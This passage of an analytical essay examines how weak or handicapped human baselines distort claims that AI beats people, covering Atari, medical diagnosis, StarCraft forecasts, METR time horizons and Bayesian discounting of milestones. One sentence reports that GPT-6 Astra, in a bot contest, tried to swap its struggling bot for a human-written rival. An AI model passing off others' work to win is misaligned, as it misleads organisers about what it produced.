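| 30 minutes | 2.61% | 1 | 2.81% | 1 |
| None | 2.83% | 3 | 3.13% | 4 |

The median hardly changed, so the time limit did not hold the agents back in most games, but it did affect how many records they beat. In three games, Rainbow-IQN was still scoring after 100 hours of play. A person has to sleep, so some of these wins came from endurance. Removing the limit is fairer to agents that play well, but it also credits them for not getting tired.

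### Sticky actions

An agent can also score well by memorising a sequence of button presses. The Atari 2600 had no source of randomness, and the Arcade Learning Environment, the software that researchers use to run its games, originally had none either. The same presses at the same moments always led to the same result, so an agent could replay a good game without looking at the screen.

Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017) used a program called the Brute to demonstrate the problem in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*. The Brute searches for good sequences of actions and repeats the best one it has found. In an earlier test, it outscored the best learning method of the time on 45 of 55 games.

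Their remedy was sticky actions, which give the software a 25% chance on every frame of repeating the previous action instead of carrying out the new one. A replay that needs 20 button changes on exactly the right frames succeeds 0.3% of the time (0.75²⁰), but an agent that watches the screen can correct for a late press.

| Game | Brute, original | Brute, sticky actions | DQN, original | DQN, sticky actions |
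|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

The Brute's scores fell sharply while DQN's barely changed, so DQN had learned to respond to the game. *Dopamine* (2018), which describes a software package for such experiments, found that sticky actions usually lowered the scores of DQN and Rainbow but left Rainbow ahead.

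Sticky actions delay an agent's response by an average of only a third of a frame, or about 6 ms, because the chance of a further delay falls by three-quarters with each frame. People need about 200 ms even for a simple response, so agents keep almost all of their speed advantage, although the rule removes the benefit of perfect replay.

Machado and colleagues also recommended that agents receive no signal when they lose a life and choose from all 18 joystick and button combinations, not just those that matter in a given game. When Toromanoff and colleagues retrained Rainbow under all three rules, its median share of the record fell from 4.20% to 2.61%. That drop is nearly as large as the gap between DQN and Rainbow under equal rules, so changing the test conditions could cancel most of the gain from several years of research.

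### Where Atari results stand

*Agent57* (2020) introduced a DeepMind agent that beat the tester's score on all 57 games in the standard set. The table takes the agent's scores after 90 billion frames from *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022), and the random, tester and record scores from Toromanoff and colleagues.

| Game | Tester | World record | Agent57 | Against tester | Against record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
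| Alien | 7,128 | 251,916 | 252,890 | 3,654% | 100% |
| Beam Rider | 16,927 | 999,999 | 283,845 | 1,716% | 28% |
| Berzerk | 2,630 | 1,057,940 | 31,565 | 1,274% | 3% |

All three results look overwhelming when compared with the tester's scores. Compared with the human records, Agent57 had caught up with the best person in Alien but was far behind in Berzerk. The agent also had far more practice than any person could, since 90 billion frames is about 47 years of continuous play.

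Fan (2021) argued in a review that the usual criteria for superhuman play underestimate what people can do. In *Learnable Behavior Control*, Fan, Zhuang and colleagues (2023) reported an agent that beat the human world record in 24 of the standard 57 games within a billion frames, or about six months of play. Its mean human-normalised score was 10,077%, about a tenth of the record holders' mean.

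Agents that learn from less experience are weaker. In *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options*, Lintunen and Machado (2026) tested an agent called Wayfarer on ten games that have long been hard for AI, with sticky actions and 38 days of play per game. Its median score was 69% of the human reference, level with the best rival they tested. No agent in the comparison got a positive score in Pitfall!

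AI passed a novice-level human baseline on every standard Atari game in 2020, and by 2023 it had beaten the world record in at least two dozen of them. In others, the best people were still ahead in the published results. The best agents had also needed far more practice than people.

### Microsoft's diagnosis study

The human baseline in Atari was weak because the player was inexperienced. The doctors in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) had a median of 12 years' experience, but they had to work alone and from memory.

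The Microsoft team used 304 consecutive cases that the New England Journal of Medicine published between 2017 and 2025, which the journal chose because they were difficult and instructive. The team turned each into an interactive exercise that starts with two or three sentences about the patient. The doctor or AI can then ask questions, order tests or commit to a diagnosis. A language model called the Gatekeeper has access to the full case file and reveals only what the doctor or AI asks for. If the published case doesn't include a requested test, the Gatekeeper makes up a plausible result. A second model compares the final diagnosis with the published one and counts it as correct if both would lead to much the same treatment.

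The team recruited 21 doctors in the United States and Britain, 17 in primary care and four who were hospital generalists. The doctors used a text chat, so they received information in the same form as the AI systems. They were told not to use search engines, language models or any other online source of medical information. The doctors attempted the 56 most recent cases and produced 764 diagnoses.

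| Who made the diagnosis | Correct | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| 21 doctors | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| GPT-4o | 49.3% | $2,745 |
| o3 | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| MAI-DxO, cheaper setting | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| MAI-DxO, most accurate setting | 85.5% | $7,184 |

The cost covers tests and a fixed $300 for each visit. In Microsoft's MAI-DxO system, one model (here OpenAI's o3) plays a panel of five doctors. One panel member tracks the most likely diagnoses, another looks for evidence against them and a third objects to expensive tests. In one case, a hospital patient had drunk hand sanitiser. On its own, o3 suspected an antibiotic, ordered brain scans and got the answer wrong at a cost of $3,431. MAI-DxO asked the patient about hand sanitiser first and got it right for $795.

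The AI figures cover all 304 cases, while the doctors' figures cover only 56. This doesn't explain the gap, because the AI systems tended to do better on those 56 than on the full set. Most of the 56 cases also appeared after the models' training data ended, so memorised answers are an unlikely explanation.

### What the doctors went without

Nori and colleagues had good reason to ban search engines, because the original cases are online and a doctor who typed in the symptoms might have found the published answer. They also wanted to measure doctors' own knowledge, not their skill with AI tools. But the ban removed guidelines and textbooks too. An offline medical library without the journal's cases would have prevented cheating and left the doctors most of their normal references.

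The doctors also worked without colleagues. Nori et al. point out that a primary care doctor who suspects an unusual cancer normally refers the patient to an oncologist, who orders the advanced tests and makes the diagnosis. The study gave no credit for a good referral. Generalists had to do specialists' work across dozens of specialties, and even the best of them diagnosed 41% of cases correctly.

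If five doctors each had an independent 20% chance of reaching the right diagnosis, the chance that at least one of them would reach it is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. A real team would gain less, because a case that baffles one generalist tends to baffle others, and the team would still have to recognise which member was right. Specialists might add more than extra generalists, but the study didn't include any.

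The doctors also had a reason to hurry. The study set no time limit, but it asked them to complete as many cases as possible, and they spent an average of 11.8 minutes on each. Doctors treating a real patient with a mysterious illness may have days to order tests, read, and discuss the case.

Nori and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits and call their figures for doctors a "first-order approximation". They add that none of the patients was healthy or had a harmless condition, so the study could not measure how often the AI would diagnose diseases that patients didn't have. They don't claim the results show how well MAI-DxO would work in a clinic.

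### Giving the doctors their tools back

A 2025 study by Daniel McDuff and colleagues at Google measured how much references help on the same kind of case. Twenty clinicians read 302 difficult published cases and listed up to ten possible diagnoses for each, first without help. For each case, one clinician could then use search engines and standard medical references, and another could use those and Google's diagnostic model. A list counted as correct if it included the right diagnosis.

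| Who made the list | Correct diagnosis in the top ten |
|---|---|
| Clinicians without help | 33.6% |
| Clinicians with search and references | 44.4% |
| Clinicians with search, references and the model | 51.7% |
| The model alone | 59.1% |

The model led unaided clinicians by 25.5 points and clinicians with references by 14.7, so normal references removed about two-fifths of the gap. If references had closed the same share of the gap in the Microsoft study, the doctors would have scored about 45%, still far behind the AI's 80%. That estimate is crude, because the Google study gave everyone the whole case at the start and used an older model. It suggests that the fourfold ratio in the Microsoft study greatly overstates the AI's advantage over doctors at work, but that the AI would probably have kept a substantial lead over individual generalists.

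Doctors don't necessarily benefit from access to AI. In a 2024 trial by Ethan Goh and colleagues, 50 doctors worked through written cases with their usual references, and half of them could also use GPT-4. The median scores were 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors who had only their usual references.

Tests with real patients usually measure how much AI helps clinicians, rather than how it compares with them. In 2025 OpenAI and Penda Health, a company that runs primary care clinics in Nairobi, reported on 39,849 patient visits. Some clinicians had an AI tool that checked their decisions during the visit and warned them of possible mistakes. Independent doctors reviewing the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians with the tool. These improvements are much smaller than a fourfold difference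 in accuracy, but the results can't be compared directly because most of the Nairobi patients had common illnesses, and the AI was helping clinicians who could already examine patients and use their normal resources.

### Which comparison answers which question

The remedy for a handicapped baseline depends on the handicap. DeepMind's tester lacked skill at those particular games, so a fair Atari comparison needs better players, under the same time limits as the agent, and more tools would not have helped much. In the Microsoft study, the remedy is to give doctors back their references, their colleagues and the option to refer a patient. No single doctor masters every specialty, so using more experienced generalists would not have solved the problem.

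A weak baseline is not useless, provided that the claim is equally modest.

| Question | Suitable comparison |
|---|---|
| Has an agent learned to play a game competently? | A newcomer after a few hours of practice |
| Does it play better than any person? | Record holders or dedicated experts, under the same time limits |
| Does a model know more medicine than a generalist can remember? | Generalists without references |
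| Would a model diagnose hard cases better than a hospital does? | Teams with specialists, references and time |
| Would patients do better if their doctor had the model? | Similar clinics with and without it |

The Microsoft study answers the third question well, but many reports treated it as an answer to the fourth. A patient in a remote clinic with one generalist and no specialist nearby may face conditions close to those of the study, so the handicapped baseline is fairly realistic there. It is much less realistic in a large teaching hospital.

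## Forecasting questions and trend lines that depend on the human comparison

A forecast of when AI will beat people has to specify which people and under what conditions. Surveys and trend lines often specify this in a few words that readers overlook, and changing those words can shift the forecast date by years.

### The StarCraft question in expert surveys

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reported a 2016 survey that asked 352 machine-learning researchers when AI would reach 32 milestones. Each researcher saw only some of the milestones, and 24 answered a question about when an AI would beat the best StarCraft II players at least half the time. According to Korzekwa, that question specified an AI that received only video of the screen.

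The median answer was six years, or 2022. Korzekwa gives 2021. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a 2019 follow-up survey and lists the 2016 result as mid-2022 in one table and early 2023 in another. Part of the difference is probably because the survey asked some people for the year by which the chance would reach 50% and others for the chance by a given year, and the two versions drew different answers. But the gaps between these summaries are small compared with the respondents' uncertainty. One of the tables puts the 25% date in 2018 and the 75% date in 2033.

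AlphaStar beat MaNa 5–0 in December 2018, earlier than any of the median dates. It did not meet the survey's terms, because it received structured game state and MaNa was not the best player in the world. The same record gives different answers to differently worded questions:

| When will an AI beat... | Answer as of December 2026 |
|---|---|
| a professional player in a match? | December 2018 |
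| the best players in half its games, with any interface? | Not established; the 2019 ladder version rated slightly below TLO |
| the best players in half its games, given only video of the screen? | No known system |
| the best players clearly, given only the screen and at human speed? | No known system |

The survey's wording limits what the AI receives but not how it acts. An AI that watched the video and then gave 1,500 perfectly aimed commands a minute would satisfy it. In early 2019, Korzekwa ran an informal poll that limited both. It asked about an agent that was very clearly better than the best people while having only screen pixels, a human-level action rate and human reaction speed. The median of 20 usable answers was two years, though most came from his friends and colleagues, and he thought he had worded the forecasting questions too loosely to infer much from the answers.

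Other questions in the 2016 survey show how strongly one condition can affect a forecast. Respondents estimated when an AI could beat the best Go players if it trained on only as many games as those players had played. The median answer was 17.6 years, or about 2034, although AlphaGo, without that limit, had beaten Lee Sedol seven weeks before the survey opened.

An Atari question had the opposite problem, because its human baseline was easy. Respondents forecast when AI would outperform professional game testers on all Atari games, and the median pointed to early 2025. Agent57 did this on the standard 57 games in 2020. If the baseline had been human world records, the question would still be open based on published results.

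The 2019 survey gives no new date for StarCraft, but its median forecasts for beating human speed runs, in which players finish a game as fast as they can, are around 2025. Speed runs reward exactly timed button presses, so a program with direct control of the game would have a large interface advantage unless the question ruled it out. The survey behind *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* asked about StarCraft again and kept the video condition, so its designers did not think AlphaStar had settled the matter.

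All the median dates for the StarCraft question have now passed. AI more likely missed them because no large laboratory has tried to meet the survey's terms since DeepMind stopped in 2019 than because it has advanced more slowly than the researchers expected. In the same survey, the median forecast for matching the best entrants in the Putnam, a difficult mathematics contest for undergraduates, was 33.8 years, or about 2050, but AI systems got full marks at the 2026 mathematical olympiad.

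Contests for AI-written programs do not test those terms. *GPT-6 Astra Tried to Replace Its StarCraft Bot With a Human-Written Rival* (Kicevski, 2026) describes one on 2 October 2026 in which GPT-6 Astra's bot struggled and the model tried to replace it with a rival that a person had written.

Forecasting platforms such as Metaculus, where members predict events and the platform later rules on what happened, have to make the same choices about wording. A question about decision quality should specify what input the AI receives, who its opponents are, and how many games they play. It should also cap the action rate during fights, because a cap on the average would have allowed AlphaStar's bursts. The question needs a rule for what happens if nobody attempts the challenge. Without one, a "no" could mean either that the AI wasn't good enough or that no company funded an attempt, so forecasters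 have to predict company budgets as well as AI ability.

### How long AI took to cross the human range

Wording also affects estimates of how long AI takes to go from beginner to expert level. Forecasters care about this span because it suggests how much warning people would get between the first competent systems and ones that beat everybody. *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* (Korzekwa, 2020) estimates that AI reached beginner level in 1998, when the original game came out, and passed the top of the human range in 2018. It gives the span as about 21 years, though those dates are 20 years apart.

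The end point is AlphaStar's win over MaNa. The page describes that level as "high professional" in its summary but "superhuman" in its table. Korzekwa says the win doesn't imply that AlphaStar was the stronger player in general, and that AlphaStar would compare less favourably if it could not give commands faster than a person. MaNa had apparently finished 13th in that year's championship circuit.

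Korzekwa also treated the two ends of the range differently, excluding an information advantage at the start but accepting a speed advantage at the end. He did not count the computer opponent that came with the 1998 game as a fair example of beginner-level play, because it could see what the other player was doing. He based the start date on his impression, from talking to people who write StarCraft programs, that a bot without this advantage could already beat a new player.

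Requiring matched conditions changes the span:

| Required end point | Date | Span from 1998 |
|---|---|---|
| Beats a strong professional with any interface | 2018 | 20 years |
| Reaches the top league with a camera and a limited action rate | 2019 | 21 years |
| Beats the best players from the screen at human speed | Not observed by December 2026 | More than 28 years |

The last row is a censored observation, meaning that the crossing has not happened yet and 28 years is only a minimum. Dropping such cases from an average makes crossings look too quick, because the slowest ones are the most likely to be unfinished. Treating 28 years as the final figure has the same effect.

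Suppose a forecaster has five tasks, of which four took AI 3, 9, 21 and 35 years to cross. With StarCraft at 20 years, the mean is 17.6. If StarCraft is unfinished after 28 years, the mean is unknown, but the median is still 21, because StarCraft falls in the upper half whenever it finishes. A forecaster can also estimate the mean by assuming that the chance of finishing is the same every year. The estimate is the total number of years observed divided by the number of finished crossings:

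(3 + 9 + 21 + 35 + 28) / 4 = 24 years

This method assumes that people kept trying throughout. If serious work on StarCraft stopped in 2019, the last seven years are weak evidence of how hard the task is. In that case 21 years is a better minimum, and the estimate falls to about 22 years. A forecaster should record when the attempts stopped as well as whether they succeeded.

### METR's time horizon

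METR, a nonprofit organisation that evaluates AI systems, uses people to measure how difficult a task is, instead of as opponents. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method:

1. Skilled people attempt a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most tasks, METR takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times as the task's length.
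2. An AI agent attempts each task six times.
3. METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the task's length.
4. The 50% time horizon is the length at which the curve predicts success half the time.

A simplified version of the curve is:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + *t* / *h*)

Here *t* is the time a person needs and *h* is the time horizon. An agent with a two-hour horizon would succeed on 80% of half-hour tasks, 50% of two-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks. In METR's actual fits, the curve's steepness varies by model.

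The horizon measures task difficulty, not how long the AI works. Agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete, but this doesn't lengthen their horizon. Repeated attempts don't either, because METR uses the success rate rather than the best attempt. People and agents generally get the same instructions and tools. The measure therefore avoids much of what distorted the game and contest results, but it depends on how long people took to complete the tasks.

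*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November update, gives the current figures. The time horizon was about an hour in March 2025 and now doubles about every 3.6 months. Public models reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. METR had warned that its old tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

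Many people extrapolate from these numbers. According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, the team behind AI 2027, a widely read scenario of rapid AI progress, called the measure the best available benchmark for extrapolating to very capable AIs.

### Who sets the human times

METR's contractors have about five years of relevant experience on average, and most attended one of the world's top 100 universities. METR compares them to a new hire or a freelancer, because they know little about the particular project. It says its times probably overestimate how long an expert would need, since professionals usually know the background to their work. If an insider would need half the time, a task that takes a contractor 27 hours would take the insider 13.5 hours.

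METR asks its contractors to finish as quickly as possible, but *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* reports that they had weak incentives to complete long tasks. For this reason, METR has played down its data on how often people succeed. The post argues that even flawed human data would be a better comparison than a fixed 50% success rate, since people also fail more often as tasks get longer. If people finish only 40% of tasks of a certain length, an AI that finishes 50% is outperforming them.

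Leaving out failures has the opposite effect to missing context. Suppose two people finish a task in 2 and 4.5 hours, and a third gives up after 8 hours. The geometric mean of the successes is 3 hours. If the third person would have needed at least 8 hours, the mean of all three is at least about 4.2 hours, so the task was harder than METR's figure suggests and an AI that completes it deserves more credit. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed METR's data and found that counting failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47%.

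### Errors in the level and errors in the trend

If every human time is wrong by the same factor, every horizon is wrong by that factor too. On a logarithmic graph, this moves the trend line up or down without changing its slope, so the doubling time stays the same. ErnestScribbler found that an error as large as the typical difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, while the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation tested.

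An error in the level still moves forecast dates, but by a fixed amount:

shift in date = doubling time × log₂(error factor) = 3.6 × log₂(2.3) ≈ 4.3 months

An error in the human times changes the trend only if the percentage error differs between short and long tasks. Suppose the measured horizon rises from 1 hour to 32 hours in 18 months, which is five doublings of 3.6 months each. If the human times are right for one-hour tasks but twice too long for 32-hour tasks, the horizon actually rose to 16 hours, which is four doublings of 4.5 months each.

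The two kinds of error have different consequences for someone who starts from 27 hours and assumes that the trend continues:

| Target | As measured | Horizons 2.3 times too long | Doubling time really 4.5 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| A working month (167 hours) | 9 months | 14 months | 12 months |
| A working year (2,000 hours) | 22 months | 27 months | 28 months |

The level error shifts the forecast by between four and five months in both rows, while the trend error grows with the distance to the target. A forecaster with a distant target should therefore worry more about whether METR timed long and short tasks the same way.

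The human baseline may not be consistent across task lengths. Cotra (2026) notes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that METR relies on estimated rather than measured times more often for long tasks. ErnestScribbler could not test whether stronger contractors attempted the harder tasks. If they did, the long tasks would take a typical contractor longer than recorded, so recent horizons are too low and the true trend is steeper. Weak incentives could have the opposite effect if people worked more slowly on tasks that took days.

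METR has already corrected one error that affected some models more than others, a mistake in regularization, which keeps a fitted curve from taking extreme values. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), the correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% and earlier models' by less. If a trend spans five doublings, cutting the horizon at its recent end by 20% and leaving the start unchanged would lengthen the doubling time by about 7%. That is a small change compared with the StarCraft surveys, where wording made a difference of years.

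Human time may also be an uneven scale of difficulty for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty for an AI rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty hardly changed between tasks that take people 2 minutes and those that take 30, but rose steadily outside that range. Going from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. A forecaster who extrapolated the growth rate from when models were moving through the 2-to-30-minute range would expect the next tenfold increase too soon, and better human timing would not correct this error.

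Cotra's own forecast shows the trouble an uncertain level can cause. In January 2026, her median prediction for the longest horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours, with 20th and 80th percentiles of 15 and 40 hours. METR then estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, up from about five hours for a model released two and a half months earlier. In March, Cotra, who by then worked at METR, wrote that her forecasts already felt "much too conservative". But the 95% interval for the 12-hour estimate ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. November's figure of up to 27 hours is close to her original median, though it comes from a different set of tasks.

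Checkable tasks are also only part of the work that forecasters care about. METR's November update added tasks that require judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, says that AI models designed evaluations for METR's staff, who found none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kinniment and colleagues find that models usually match or beat skilled people on coding and optimisation tasks and are improving on hard-to-score tasks. Timing contractors more accurately cannot correct for work that the tasks leave out, so the 27 hours should not be read as 27 hours of professional work in general.

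### A League of Legends match that fixed the conditions in advance

A forecasting question can be no clearer than the contest that would settle it, and developers rarely announce a contest's conditions in advance. Elon Musk, whose company xAI makes the Grok models, did so on 25 November 2025, when he proposed that the coming Grok 5 play the best human League of Legends team in 2026. Under the conditions reported in Sheep Esports' *Grok 5 wants to face the best LoL team* (2025), Grok would watch the game through a camera, and its reaction time and click rate would stay within average human limits. It would learn by reading and experimenting, without game-specific training or access to the game's internal data.

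These terms address players' complaints about earlier matches. After OG lost to OpenAI Five in 2019, its captain, Johan Sundstein, said the machine could "out-reflex you over and over". Musk's conditions would remove the structured game state that OpenAI Five received and slow the AI's first response.

These limits still leave some advantages open. A limit on click rate doesn't limit accuracy, so Grok could still make every click land where it intended. If one model controlled all five characters, it could also coordinate them without speaking, as OpenAI Five did. The announcement did not settle whether five separate copies would have to communicate as people do.

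The limit on reaction time might even favour the humans. Regular League of Legends players react faster than the average adult, so an AI limited to the average adult's speed would be at a disadvantage against professionals.

Sheep Esports (2025) reported that T1, the 2025 world champions, accepted the challenge and that a co-founder of Riot Games, which makes League of Legends, told Musk they should discuss it. Most commentators expected T1 to win under those conditions. No outlet appears to have reported such a match by early December 2026. That is weak evidence about Grok's ability, since a company can drop a match for commercial reasons. The case resembles the StarCraft question that nobody has tried to answer. A forecaster answering "Will Grok 5 beat T1 in 2026?" would mainly have been predicting whether the match would take place.

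### World of Warcraft without the screen

In October 2026 GPT-6 Astra played the online role-playing game World of Warcraft under almost the opposite conditions. Downing (2026), in *ChatGPT-6 Astra plays World of Warcraft 'blind'*, reports that the model connected to a private server through an open-source program called agent-wow and never received an image of the game. It finished the starting zone for orc characters in 40 minutes without dying.

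克雷西 (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra盲打魔兽世界，40分钟刷穿新手村*, describes how GPT-6 Astra played World of Warcraft without seeing the screen. It subscribed to 28 types of message that the server sends to players' computers. Where a person sees a boar running towards them, it received a message with the boar's coordinates, direction, speed and health. It wrote a Python script to turn these messages into a constantly updated model of the world. It read quest requirements and enemy locations from the server's database files, and wrote a program that calculated routes from the server's map of walkable ground. In a few places that map omitted a wall, and the character walked through it.

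Few AI systems have had a larger interface advantage, and the run had no human baseline. The article says the model did better than many new players but gives no human times to compare with its 40 minutes. The zone is also easy because it is meant to teach beginners. The developer compared the database files to a player spending hours on Wowhead, a website that lists quests and their locations. By that standard, a fair human opponent would be an experienced player with the website open, who could probably also finish the zone without dying.

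However, the model built much of the interface itself. OpenAI's engineers decided what data the Dota 2 agents would receive, and DeepMind's did the same for AlphaStar. Here, agent-wow supplied the connection and a system for adding modules, and the developer started the run with a single prompt. The model chose the messages, interpreted them and wrote the route finder when it needed one. It also made some sensible decisions about the game, such as learning new skills before entering the last cave and collecting two quests there to avoid a second trip.

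The run has no bearing on the survey's StarCraft question, because an AI that reads network data has not played from the screen. It is good evidence for a forecast about software work, where a program can usually connect to the data directly and building that connection is part of the job. The developer next plans to test whether one agent can reach level 80 alone, and whether 25 agents can complete Icecrown Citadel, a group challenge that took human teams months of preparation. Anyone writing a forecasting question about the Icecrown attempt will have to decide whether the agents may read the server's files.

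## How to discount a milestone

When an AI wins with an interface advantage, a forecaster wants to know how long the same win would have taken without it. The table gives a partial answer from cases since 2011. An aided win is a victory, or a score good enough to win, that the system achieved with the listed advantage. The last column gives the time until an AI reached a similar standard with that advantage reduced or removed.

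| System and aided win | Advantage | Removed later? | Advantages left | Time to a win under closer conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watson, 2011 | Buzzer timing | No | All | No retest |
| OpenAI Five, August 2018 | Special rules, exact game data | Most of the rules | Game data, small hero pool | 8 months |
| AlphaStar, December 2018 | Whole-map view, bursts of commands | Mostly | Exact data on units | No such win |
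| Gran Turismo solo laps, 2020 | Exact track data | Yes | Fast reactions | About 4 years |
| GT Sophy in traffic, October 2021 | Exact data on cars, fast reactions | Not against people | All | No retest |
| Swift, 2022 | Motion tracking in preparation | Yes, for MonoRace | Motion sensor, fast controls | About 3 years |
| o1-ioi, 2024 | 10,000 submissions | Yes, for o3 | Many parallel drafts | 5 months |
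| Ace, 2025 | Fast reactions, cameras around the court | No | All | No retest |

The four completed gaps average about two years, but this excludes half of the systems. AlphaStar never repeated its win over a top professional under more closely matched conditions, and nobody ran a second test of Watson, GT Sophy or Ace. The lack of a second test isn't evidence that the tasks are hard, since a company that has already won has little reason to pay for a more difficult rematch.

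The completed gaps also mix research time with waiting time. Different teams built Swift and MonoRace, and MonoRace's win had to wait until someone organised a contest that banned motion tracking. A forecaster might therefore expect a gap of a few months to four years when developers keep trying, while allowing for a much longer one when they stop.

### A procedure in five steps

1. Name the question that the forecast has to answer.
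2. List the system's advantages over its opponents.
3. Look for an ablation or a rematch under tighter rules.
4. Ask whether the human side was handicapped.
5. Update the estimate, using numbers.

The advantages that need a discount depend on whether the question is about winning in practice, decision quality or general progress. Fast reactions count fully in a forecast about steering a harbour crane, but not at all in one about planning with a week to think. Korzekwa, like Madan, cared most about decisions, because everyone already knew that computers are fast.

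The seven dimensions of fairness that Canaan and colleagues describe can serve as a checklist for the second step. Some advantages are part of what a contest measures. Canaan and colleagues point out that strength is a fair advantage in weightlifting, but that chess would be unfair if stronger people got better pieces. They also cite rules that Peter Stone, now Sony AI's chief scientist, and his colleagues proposed for a football match between robots and people. The robots should not run much faster than a person can, and should communicate only through sounds that people can hear. If the robots won under these rules, most people would agree that they had won at football and not at a similar-looking game.

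StarCraft II is a harder case because its designers had human limits in mind, so removing those limits changes the game. Vinyals and colleagues limited AlphaStar's speed for this reason. A reader commenting on Korzekwa's article gives the example of two types of unit, Stalkers and Immortals. A large army of Stalkers is supposed to lose to a large army of Immortals, but it can win if the player controls each Stalker well enough. An AI with that control can ignore part of the strategy that people need, so it is playing a simpler game than its opponent.

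Most rematches change several things at once, so they aren't good ablations. *On Your Own* (2025) describes a racing drone that outperformed professional pilots in an arena with equipment for measuring its exact position, which the team could use to tune its software. In an arena without that equipment, the drone was only competitive with a champion. The equipment probably helped, but the comparison also changes from professional pilots to a champion, so we can't attribute the whole drop to the equipment.

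Removing one advantage can introduce another. When Vasco and colleagues replaced Gran Turismo's exact track map with an image of only 64 by 64 pixels, they paused the game for the agent during training to keep the image synchronized with the other sensor data. Human drivers get no such pause, so the researchers also ran the trained agent in real time. It still lapped faster than the best of more than 130,000 human players.

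Sometimes only an indirect comparison is available. Lee and colleagues had their camera-based agent and a Gran Turismo champion with several world titles run the same races separately against the game's built-in drivers. The champion had unlimited practice and three attempts at each race, and the agent still won by larger margins. But the agent had trained against those drivers, so the result is good evidence that it had learned to beat them and weaker evidence that it would beat the champion in a shared race.

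If there is no rematch, the system's mistakes can be informative. Wurman and colleagues report that GT Sophy took the first chance to pass on a straight, even when this left the other driver room to pass it back. It also fought to overtake drivers who were about to slow down for a penalty, where an experienced racer would have waited. Its speed hid these errors of judgement, which suggest that strategy contributed little to its winning margin.

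Handicapping the human weakens the evidence in the same way as helping the AI. A mediocre AI can more easily beat a doctor who has no reference books or an Atari player who has practiced for two hours. A forecaster can therefore account for both problems with one number, the probability that the AI would have won even if it were no better than humans.

### The update in numbers

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, turns these judgements into an estimate. The forecaster needs three numbers: the prior, which is the probability before the match that the system makes better decisions than experts; the chance *a* that it wins if it does; and the chance *b* that it wins if it does not. After a win, the estimate becomes:

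new estimate = (prior × *a*) / (prior × *a* + (1 − prior) × *b*)

Let the prior be 0.3. In an aided match, suppose that the system would win with probability 0.9 if its decisions were better and 0.6 if they were not:

(0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.6) = 0.27 / 0.69 = 0.39

Under matched conditions, a system without better decisions would rarely win. If *a* stays at 0.9 and *b* falls to 0.15, the same victory moves the estimate much further:

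(0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.15) = 0.27 / 0.375 = 0.72

The value of *b* is a judgement, so the forecaster should check how much the answer depends on it. The table keeps the prior at 0.3 and *a* at 0.9.

| Chance of winning without better decisions (*b*) | Estimate after a win | Estimate after a loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.72 | 0.05 |
| 0.30 | 0.56 | 0.06 |
| 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.07 |
| 0.60 | 0.39 | 0.10 |
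| 0.75 | 0.34 | 0.15 |
| 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

Two forecasters who differ only on whether *b* is 0.3 or 0.6 will end up 17 percentage points apart after watching the same match. The value of *a* matters much less. If a system with better decisions and an interface advantage would win 97% of the time instead of 90%, the estimate would rise only from 0.39 to 0.41. An ablation is valuable because it gives the forecaster a reason to choose a particular value of *b*.

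Without an ablation, the best guide to *b* is how weaker players have done with the same advantage. Earlier StarCraft programs were faster than AlphaStar but still lost to good amateurs, so 0.9 would be too high for AlphaStar. A high value is more reasonable for Watson, because the buzzer could have given it the win even if it knew less than its rivals. With *b* at 0.8, Watson's victory would raise the estimate only from 0.30 to 0.33.

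Repeated wins under the same conditions add less evidence than they seem to. AlphaStar won ten games in a row in December 2018. A forecaster who applied the aided figures to each game separately would reach 0.96 after the tenth, which is far too confident. The 0.6 mostly reflects doubt about whether the advantage is large enough to beat these opponents, and if it is large enough in the first game, it is probably large enough in the next nine. Ten wins make luck an unlikely explanation, but they are almost no evidence against the interface explanation. One win after the developers had removed the advantage would be stronger evidence than the repeated wins.

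A loss in spite of an advantage, shown in the last column of the table, should lower the estimate from 0.30 to 0.10, a larger change than the increase from an aided win. GT Sophy's defeat in July 2021 was such a loss. The low estimate would have been right for that version but out of date by the October rematch.

### Moving the date or shrinking the weight

A forecaster can discount a milestone by moving it to a later date or by giving it less weight. Moving the date suits a question about the same task under stricter conditions. For example, if the question is when a drone first beat champion pilots without outside tracking equipment, the answer is 2025, not 2022, and the 2025 date deserves full weight.

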